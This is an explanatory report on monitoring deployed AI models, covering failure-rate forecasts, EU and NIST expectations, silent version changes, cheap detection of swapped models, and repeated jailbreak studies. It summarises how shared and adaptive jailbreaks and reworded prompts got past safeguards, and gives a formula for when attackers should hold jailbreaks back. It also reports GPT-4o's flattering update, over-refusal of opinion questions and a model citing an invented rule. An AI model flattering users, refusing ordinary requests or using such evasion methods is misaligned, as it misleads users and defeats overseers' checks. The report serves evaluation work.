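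The forecast and the outcome can match without either being the true failure rate, because the same graders produced both. A grader that mistakes sarcasm for harassment will do so before and after release, and the two figures will agree. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but did not publish the graders' error rates. In the rarest categories, the graders flagged fewer than five answers per 100,000, so they must have wrongly flagged very few good answers. Even those few could make up most of the flags, as the illustration above shows.

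### Rates that move during one deployment

The study also tracked weekly failure rates. In a typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but in the categories that changed most, the differences between models were larger.

OpenAI was changing the system prompt and making other adjustments during those deployments. People's use of ChatGPT changes too, for example when students go on holiday. A rate that rose partway through a deployment could reflect new instructions, different users or both, and the weekly figures are not enough to tell which. They therefore don't show that the choice of model matters less than the week in which it is measured.

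The finding is still a reason not to judge an update by comparing only the week before it with the week after. Comparing several weeks on each side, and recording every other change to the service, would be fairer. For forecasting, Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling only the most recent conversations may have worked better than sampling from a long period, although the same uncertainty about causes applies.

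### Whose conversations did the study leave out?

The main analysis excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, the interface through which firms connect OpenAI's models to their own software. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The insurer's staff use a business service and ask it to summarise customers' files, so their conversations would have been excluded for both reasons. The published rates describe consumers chatting with ChatGPT, and the rates for business use could be higher or lower.

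Such gaps exist partly because privacy promises to business customers can prevent a provider from sharing information about their use, as Rao and colleagues note. A promise that protects the insurer's claimants can therefore also leave the insurer without published evidence about services like its own.

Agents are difficult to simulate because they change things outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the researchers are trying to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees and had another model imitate the tools. When that model could consult the original task record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge model that saw a real ending and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close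 to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. Failure rates were also similar to the real ones when the same model did the work in both settings. The result is promising for coding at OpenAI, but it doesn't yet show that the method would work for a claims system with different tools and less careful users.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the study without OpenAI's records. The researchers repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Peng and colleagues used to test their filter. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, before people commonly gave models long tasks with tools. The insurer's past conversations would probably be a better guide to its own use.

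No version of the method can reliably find failures that are too rare for the size of its sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss.

### Reports from outside the company

People outside the company find some of the failures that sampling misses. In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who report a fault. A bounty attracts people who are trying to break the safeguards, while most users in a random sample are not. The company can't calculate a failure rate from these reports unless it also knows how many attempts failed. Six months without a report might mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the reward is too small to interest skilled attackers.

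Government institutes have more expertise and sometimes better access. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Fable 5's safeguards. Repeating such tests on the released service shows whether its safeguards still work with all the current filters. Like a bounty, this measures what a determined attacker can achieve, so the insurer could not use a good result to estimate how often its staff will get a bad answer.

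Incident reports cover harm that has happened or nearly happened. Rao and colleagues list three public collections, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each uses its own criteria, so an event may count in one but not another. A participant in a NIST workshop complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A strange chatbot answer that goes viral is therefore more likely to be recorded than a hundred wrong letters to policyholders. Reports may increase because there is more harm, because more people are using the models or because more journalists are covering the subject.

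### What do the EU and NIST expect after release?

The European Union has the most detailed expectations. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and developers can sign a code of practice to show that they meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing is optional and developers may show compliance in other ways. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

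The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on general-purpose AI (GPAI), has a safety chapter that applies to models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. After releasing such a model, signatories must keep gathering information about what it can do and how it behaves, and use this to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. If they are not, signatories must restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The code lists examples of suitable methods for gathering information, including bug bounties, user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logs and the monitoring of public forums. Signatories must take the list into account but do not have to use every method on it.

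Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought where one exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing a model with and without its safeguards could show whether an improvement came from the weights or from the filters around them, which is usually unclear at launch. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

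Developers must file a report on the model with the EU's AI Office before release and keep it up to date. It must describe the versions on offer and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Under Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider reporting an incident to be an admission of wrongdoing. Companies may still hesitate to report, since a claimant's lawyer could try to use the report against them.

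The Act has a separate reporting duty for *high-risk systems*, meaning AI systems used in ways the law singles out as dangerous. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) aim to match the OECD's incident framework wherever possible, which would make the records easier to compare. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives the latest reporting deadlines as ten days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation into the cause. This conflicts with rapid repair, because the quickest fix may destroy the evidence. The reporting deadlines would apply to the insurer's assistant only if the Act classed that use as high-risk.

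In the United States, NIST calls monitoring after release a crucial practice, but its March 2026 report sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to list what monitoring still lacks. They divide it into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. Workshop participants said that they lacked trusted standards, and that it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to unusual results. A firm can use the six areas as a checklist for its own plans, but it must choose the measures and limits itself.

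Developers' own policies do little to fill the gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Nine companies scored 10% or less on having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release, and ten scored 10% or less on having a way to add such discoveries to their risk assessments. All 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so the EU's limit on delaying publication adds to the commitments of any company that signs.

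These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises in public. Developers also revise these commitments, so individual scores from 2025 may be out of date. The review found that none of the 12 companies had set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such a limit, a monitoring team can show that a safeguard has weakened, but the company has not said in advance at what point it would restrict the model.

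## Can outsiders tell which version was tested?

A published safety result supports a decision to use a model only if the service on sale matches the one the developer tested. Suppose the insurer reads in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's abilities and risks, that the model resisted 98% of jailbreaks. If the provider has since loosened a classifier or pointed the model's name to another snapshot, the 98% figure applies to a service that is no longer sold. The provider can check its own records for such changes, but the insurer has only the provider's public documents and whatever the service returns with each answer.

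### Linking a test to a service

Researchers call the connection between a test and a service a *chain of custody*, after the records police keep to show that nobody has swapped the evidence. It has three parts. The safety evaluation must name the snapshot the developer tested. The service must return an identifier showing which snapshot produced each answer. The provider must say which changes will make it repeat its tests or narrow the claims it based on the earlier tests.

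The last link is necessary because a service can change under the same identifier, as Fable 5 did when it returned from its suspension with a new classifier. There is also a theoretical reason to retest. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that tests of a model's visible answers cannot guarantee that it will still behave well after an update. The argument doesn't show how often updates cause harm.

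OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 is unusually thorough, but the system card does not specify which dated snapshot of the model produced its safety scores. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, the card gives scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while developers buy snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Companies can update a model without announcing it, so outsiders may not know whether the version in use is the one that was tested. To find out how much companies disclose, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and smaller developers such as Cohere. They used 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and safety evaluations. The mean score was 16.4 out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

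The answers to individual questions are more informative to a buyer than the total, which is of little use because it adds points for long retirement notices to points for traceable safety tests.

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Published safety figures | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| Terms that allow independent benchmarking | 3 |
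| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A changelog that marks safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to a published evaluation | 0 |

Seven of the nine publish safety figures, but none lets an outsider confirm that the figures describe the model on sale. Anthropic came closest, stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it makes those figures a poor description of what customers get. Customers also have to trust the provider that the snapshot name a service returns is correct.

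One author did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the services. The other checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The paper also gives the number of providers that document behaviour changes in existing versions as four in one place and three in another. The zero in the last row is probably more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched archived pages and technical references for counterexamples. It does not cover what the companies record internally.

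The seven hosting companies answered four extra questions, and six of them scored three out of four. One of these six, Replicate, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files that changes if they change. A customer can record the hash during testing and compare it later. The customer still has to trust that Replicate runs the files it hashed, but the hash would reveal an accidental or routine change.

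A buyer who wants to run its own tests should read the contract first, because six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking outright or ban competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, even though it earned the largest share of the points available to it.

### The ICML audit

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reached the same conclusion from a different sample of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 had public documentation that met the full chain-of-custody standard. The paper also tested what deployed services did, which matters because two reviews of public documents could miss the same things.

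It ran four small probes. The first looked at answers that redirect the user for safety reasons without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss. The second compared services offering DeepSeek V3, and the third compared languages within a single deployment. The fourth repeated prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness from the answers. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date.

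The probes could not show what caused the differences. A difference over the 30 days, for example, could come from new weights, a new filter, different hardware or a revised system prompt, and no public information links any of these to the version the developer tested. The language result is a warning for an insurer with customers in several countries, because a provider's safety figures may come mostly from tests in English.

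The forum post *the name is not the model* describes a model that refused differently depending on the route a request took. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered rule that did not appear in the logged prompt. Even this explanation did not help the caller, who could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or the hosting company had added it out of sight.

### How outsiders detect a changed model

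The simplest way to look for a change is to send the same prompts every week and compare the answers. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently twice, and a single different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a collection of answers from a service with a collection from a reference copy of the model. They measured whether answers from different sources differed more than answers from the same source. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as heavy quantization. It was much less likely to detect a milder reduction in precision.

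In summer 2024, they applied the test to 31 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model served by one provider), all offering Meta's public Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed about as much as another developer's model would. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and that no provider saw the results before publication.

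Each of those audits cost less than a dollar, but hourly checks add up. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method. Some services report the probabilities the model gave to several possible next tokens. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token back and tracked the average probabilities. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

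Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some reassurance for customers who use its snapshots. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI services, reported probabilities.

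Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They looked for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the model's reply. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same word.

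Three identical answers to one such prompt would not be enough evidence that the model had changed. If the two words are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. It would do so on all five of five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The researchers used five prompts with three answers each, and in 23 days they found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

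These methods work best when the provider is not trying to hide anything. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute another model for only some requests, or evade benchmark tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's. It also warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

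The cheapest monitoring methods can miss major changes in safety because they send only harmless prompts, such as the letter "x". A classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons lets those prompts through, so if the provider removed it, these methods would detect no change.

### Why a detected change is not yet a regression

Suppose the insurer's fraud team asks the service ten times in March how people fake whiplash injuries and gets two refusals. When the team asks the same question ten times in September, it gets eight.

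To see whether chance could explain this, the insurer can pool the 20 answers and divide them at random into two groups of ten. Of the 184,756 ways to do so, 4,252 (2.3%) leave a gap of at least six refusals between the groups. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the insurer has fairly good evidence that the service changed. If it ran such a test every week, though, a 5% threshold would produce two or three false alarms a year.

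The insurer can't tell from this result whether the service got safer. The extra refusals would be an improvement if a claimant planning a fraud had asked the question, but for fraud investigators they are over-refusal. And if the service had answered every time but started inventing details in September, the refusal count would not have changed.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, extends the comparison to a whole set of requests. It defines drift as

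D = the probability that a request gets a different outcome from the new version than from the old one

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 30 of the insurer's 1,000 saved requests get different outcomes, D is 3%, whether the new outcomes are better or worse. *RADE* therefore uses D to find the requests that someone should read, and adds a separate check of whether answers are correct.

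Randomness complicates this measure too. If a model refuses a particular request 20% of the time, two runs will disagree 32% of the time even if the model hasn't been updated. The insurer should therefore first measure how often two runs of the old version disagree, and worry only about disagreement above that rate.

Larger changes in wording are not necessarily more harmful. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much two services' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team detected one case in which the output tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

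### When should a provider have to disclose a change?

Rules that require disclosure of a "material" or "substantial" change leave providers to decide which changes qualify. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

A *capability trigger* applies when an update moves benchmark scores past a set limit, significantly changes refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives the model a new dangerous ability. The provider would then have to repeat the full safety evaluation. A *drift trigger* applies when answers to a large set of fixed prompts shift past a limit while the model keeps its name. The provider would then have to update the documentation. A *component trigger* applies whenever the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the router, the tools or the computing budget. The provider would then have to log and disclose the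 change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would probably help customers the most. It depends on what the provider did, so nobody has to agree first on how much drift is too much. It would have covered both OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time and Fable 5's new classifier. But a provider that adjusts its service every day could bury the important notices among trivial ones.

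The other two triggers need numerical limits, and the paper gives only example values. Providers could also learn to keep answers steady on the reference prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones. They also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, since outsiders can't easily check a provider's disclosures if its contract forbids testing.

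### Fable 5's hidden limits

Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026 raised the question of whether a provider should ever hide what its safeguards do. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card that it would, without telling users, reduce the quality of answers to requests that appeared to be "targeting frontier LLM development", such as help building the infrastructure to train a large model. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

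According to the system card passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness by methods such as modifying the prompt, without switching to another model. Futurism instead described the measure as quietly moving people to weaker models. Because the model would not change, an accurate identifier would still have read "Fable 5" on a deliberately weakened answer, so outsiders could not have used it to detect the measure.

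Anthropic had published the policy, so this was not strictly a silent update, but users could not tell when it applied to them. An outsider sampling 1,000 ordinary requests would have had about a 74% chance of including none that the limits affected, and even an affected answer might have looked like a genuine failure. Critics worried that academic researchers would not be able to benchmark the model. Anyone measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research, which is itself a safety question, might have got a falsely low result.

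Anthropic reversed the decision late on 10 June and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, but Anthropic said flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would also receive a reason, according to a follow-up by Fortune (2026).

Developers have a reasonable security argument for hiding some of this. An attacker who sees that a request was blocked knows to try different wording, while one who gets a plausible but poor answer may give up or waste time on it. Publishing exactly what a classifier looks for would help people evade it, and announcing a weakness before it is fixed would help them exploit it.

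That argument justifies keeping detection rules private and delaying some announcements, but it is a much weaker reason to hide from users that a safeguard has altered their answer. A well-funded rival could compare Fable 5's work with another model's and notice the difference, but a student would be more likely to blame the model or their own code. Providers could publish the date of a safeguard change and its measured effect on legitimate requests, and show the rules only to trusted evaluators. The insurer would need at least the date to know when to retest, even if its contract specifies a fixed snapshot of the model.

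## Does the same product become safer with time?

Researchers who tested the same products repeatedly found that safety improved unevenly across updates, even though developers repair the faults that people report. The products usually got better at resisting jailbreaks that were already public. They improved much less against new ones, and some updates made their behaviour worse.

### Repeated tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

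Much of the public evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI offered several dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the same time and outsiders could run the same test on each. Those models are out of date, but the results varied with the method used, which still matters to anyone reading a safety chart today.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%, although a difference of six questions could easily be chance. They then added the jailbreak with the most votes on a public website. GPT-4 became much better at resisting it, answering 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 hardly changed, going from 100%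 to 96%.

GPT-4 also refused more often in general. It answered 97.6% of a set of opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June, and it explained its refusals much less. A customer might welcome a model that doesn't give opinions, but one who uses it to simulate survey respondents would call this over-refusal.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended to models from 2024) tested successive model snapshots against three automated jailbreak methods. The most resistant GPT-3.5 snapshot was from November 2023, and the next one, from January 2024, was weaker. GPT-4's January 2024 snapshot resisted all three methods best, but its April 2024 snapshot was the weakest against one of them. GPT-4o mostly improved between May and November 2024. At the time, the alias `gpt-4` still pointed to the June 2023 snapshot, which was the weakest against the other two methods,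 so customers who didn't choose a snapshot got one of the less resistant versions.

Despite its resistance, the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 did much worse than the other two snapshots at labeling sentences as positive or negative. It scored 18.9%, against their 87.4% and 74.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems caused the drop. They also noticed that this snapshot often ignored the required answer format, so some of its errors may have been correct labels in the wrong form, though these would also have made an automated claims process fail.

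*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), since renamed *JailbreakRadar*, tested the models customers got when they requested them by alias, repeating the attacks every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, and most hand-written jailbreaks stopped working. The success rates of three automated methods remained fairly stable. Results for GPT-4, whose alias did not move, changed little.

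The alias had skipped the November snapshot. A customer using the alias would therefore have seen resistance to jailbreaks improve in February, while a customer who upgraded to the same weights from the November snapshot would have seen it decline.

### Old attacks and new ones

The result of a repeated test depends heavily on whether the attacks change along with the product. Researchers write a *fixed attack set* once and replay it unchanged against later versions. They revise an *adaptive attack* to target the version and safeguards they are testing.

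*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) ran both a fixed and an adaptive test on the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred the model from answering. The fixed test paired each question with 24 jailbreaks that people had shared online, and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate fell by about a third in eight months, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. In the adaptive test, software generated new attacks for each snapshot, with up to 25 tries per question. These succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three snapshots, so this test showed little or no improvement.

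Some of those successes needed no attack. When Takemoto asked the November snapshot each plain question 25 times, the model directly answered 34.4% of the questions at least once. Many of these concerned political campaigning or legal advice, which pose little danger. The generated attacks could also drift from the original question, so some successes may be answers to a milder one. But the contrast is just as clear for the 30 questions about illegal activity. Asking them plainly never worked, while the shared jailbreaks worked on 10% of them and the new attacks on 60%.

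Takemoto's shared jailbreaks came from *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023). Shen's team collected 1,405 jailbreaks from sites such as Reddit and Discord and tested 55 from the largest groups on the same three snapshots. The table combines the two studies.

| Share of forbidden questions answered by GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak (Shen and colleagues) | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
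| Average of 55 shared jailbreaks (Shen and colleagues) | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Most effective shared jailbreak (Shen and colleagues) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Any of 24 shared jailbreaks (Takemoto) | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| New attacks for each snapshot (Takemoto) | over 80% | over 80% | 81.0% |

The November figures for shared jailbreaks differ widely, at 10.3% and 51.3%, mainly because Shen and colleagues averaged over all the jailbreaks, while Takemoto counted a success if any of 24 worked. Takemoto's method is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can try one jailbreak after another.

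The first row shows that GPT-3.5 did not become any less likely to answer forbidden questions asked outright. By November, adding a shared jailbreak made an answer less likely. The November snapshot even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of these jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks.

They then reworded the jailbreaks. Changing a tenth of the words raised the success rate of the most effective one from 47.7% to 85.7%, and beating the original rate typically took fewer than ten attempts. The average success rate recovered much less, reaching 38.8% with the best rewording method, compared with 67.1% in June. The safeguard therefore still gave some protection after the attacks changed, but not against the strongest of them.

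### Why a fixed attack set overstates progress

Developers can train a filter on a public list of attacks, and a later test with the same list then mostly measures how well the filter recognizes attacks it was trained on.

Even if no developer had ever seen the list, it would make later versions look safer than they are, because it consists of attacks that worked on earlier versions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, each with an independent 10% chance of working on each version. About 100 will work on the first version, and researchers list those. Only about ten of them will work on the second version, which looks like a 90% improvement. But about 90 of the 900 unlisted attacks will now work too, so the second version is as vulnerable as the first. Real versions resemble each other more than this, which makes the effect smaller.

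Fixed sets are still useful for catching regressions, because the insurer can cheaply rerun a saved list after every update and see whether any old jailbreak works again. A fixed set also resembles much of the misuse that a service receives. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their main data because these cost more, require expertise and are less common than prompts that people copy from one another. In the data of Shen and colleagues, 79% of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. The November safeguard did protect an insurer whose typical attacker is a customer pasting something from a website. But 28 of the accounts kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and anyone could copy the results.

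Adaptive tests can err in the other direction and miss progress. Takemoto's successful attacks on the November snapshot took 4.1 tries on average. If a later version required 400, the success rate might be the same in a test with no limit on tries, even though a provider that bans accounts after repeated violations would stop most attackers of the later version. The results of a good adaptive test therefore include how many tries or hours each success took.

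More recent defences have also done well on old attacks and badly on new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These were research defences, without the account checks and monitoring of a commercial service, so ChatGPT or Claude might resist attacks better. A buyer should still ask whether a near-zero rate in a system card comes from attacks designed for that system.

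### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Attack success rates also depend on the judge, the grader that labels each attack a success or a failure. Chu and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 94.8% of 640 responses. *JailMeter* (2026) tested the same judge on other answers, under a rule that an attack succeeds only if the model understands the harmful request and answers it completely. The judge identified 98.6% of the real successes, but it also tended to accept any answer that sounded willing, so only 23.6% of the answers it marked as successes were real ones.

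*JailMeter* also proposes its own judge, which is a reason for caution. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The judges from *JailbreakRadar* and *JailMeter* agreed less closely with the human labels than the best three judges, particularly on answers that neither refused nor clearly complied.

A lenient judge can also distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model's old version either refused harmful requests or helped with them, and the new version replies with safe general information. A judge that counts any answer that sounds willing as a successful attack would hide the improvement or even make the new version look less safe. If two studies used different judges, a drop in the attack success rate from 80% in one to 60% in the other does not show that the product became safer.

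### Attacks that nobody has used yet

Even an adaptive test covers only the attacks that someone is willing to reveal. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that skilled attackers have good reason to wait. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover and fix, while a more capable model would give the attacker more in return. The essay makes the trade-off precise with a simple formula for the expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using the jailbreak today:

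U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Here h is the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half, and τ is the time in which models' capabilities double. The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak survives the wait. The second is the growth in its value, on the assumption that each doubling of capability adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The value is highest at

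Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ

and if this is negative, the attacker should not wait at all. The essay takes 4.3 months for τ, based on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks how long a task AI models can complete. With that figure, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles its expected value. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of less than about three months should use it immediately.

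If the formula is roughly right, fast repair pushes attackers to use their methods early, while models can do less damage and the provider can learn from the attempt. Attack success rates don't measure this benefit. An incentive to wait can also arise within a single deployment. Someone who finds a way to fool the insurer's assistant while it only summarises files would do better to wait until it can approve payments.

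The argument's weak point is that outsiders don't know how long a private jailbreak keeps working, or how many exist. Attackers may also have reasons not to wait, such as needing money now or fearing that a rival will use the same jailbreak first. The essay's evidence for stockpiling is mostly an analogy with unpublished software flaws, which last a median of about five years by one estimate it cites. It concedes that the safeguards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to be improving. The argument gives no estimate of how vulnerable these products are, but it is a good reason not to treat a quiet year as proof of safety, since a year could be quiet because safeguards are strong or because attackers are waiting.

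### Two updates to ChatGPT

One of the best-known cases of a product getting worse did not involve attackers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and it began to flatter users much more. It also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and started a rollback on 28 April.

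OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the combined changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its standard pre-release tests looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery and went ahead. Replaying old jailbreaks would not have caught the problem, since users were getting the bad answers to ordinary questions.

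The update of 3 October 2025, by contrast, reportedly improved ChatGPT's responses. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that substandard responses fell by 65% in conversations that suggested psychosis or mania, by 65% in those about suicide or self-harm, and by about 80% in those where users showed an unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

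OpenAI made those estimates itself, using standards it wrote with advice from clinicians. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The reviewers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, which suggests that a good answer in these conversations is hard to define.

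The two sets of percentages have different baselines, since OpenAI's estimates compare the update with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians' reviews are better evidence that the answers improved, but only OpenAI's estimates indicate how often bad answers reached users. Both show a substantial improvement, so it is fairly likely that the update helped. The exact size of the drop is less certain, because failure rates also vary from week to week within one deployment.

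Nor is such a gain necessarily permanent, as GPT-5.6 Sol's weaker results in simulated self-harm conversations suggested ten months later.

### What older software suggests

Operating systems have a much longer record of repairs than chatbots do. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined whether software becomes more secure with age, using seven and a half years of data on 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. The original code improved slowly, with people reporting fewer vulnerabilities in it as time passed. Half of the reported vulnerabilities in the original code had lasted at least 2.6 years from the start of the study, and 38% of all reported vulnerabilities came from later changes to the code.

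*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured the *honeymoon*, the time between a program's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability. Its length depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the program, and much less on code quality. New releases that reused a lot of old code also contained old vulnerabilities. Finding no vulnerabilities in a product's first months may therefore mean only that attackers are still learning how it works.

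A toy model with invented numbers shows how constant repair can fail to produce constant improvement. Suppose a product starts with 100 flaws that attackers can use. Each month the developer repairs 10% of them, and attackers find or updates introduce five new ones:

flaws next month = 0.9 × flaws this month + 5

The number of flaws falls to 95 after one month and to about 64 after a year, but it falls by only another ten in the second year. It never goes below 50, because at 50 the developer repairs five flaws a month and five new ones replace them. A product that starts with only 30 flaws gets worse, reaching about 44 after a year, even though its developer repairs the same share of flaws each month.

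The developer can lower the floor from 50 to 25 either by repairing 20% of flaws each month or by halving the number of new ones. Faster repair gets there sooner, leaving about 30 flaws after a year, compared with 46 if the developer halves the new ones. But if rushed repairs create new flaws, the developer loses part of that advantage.

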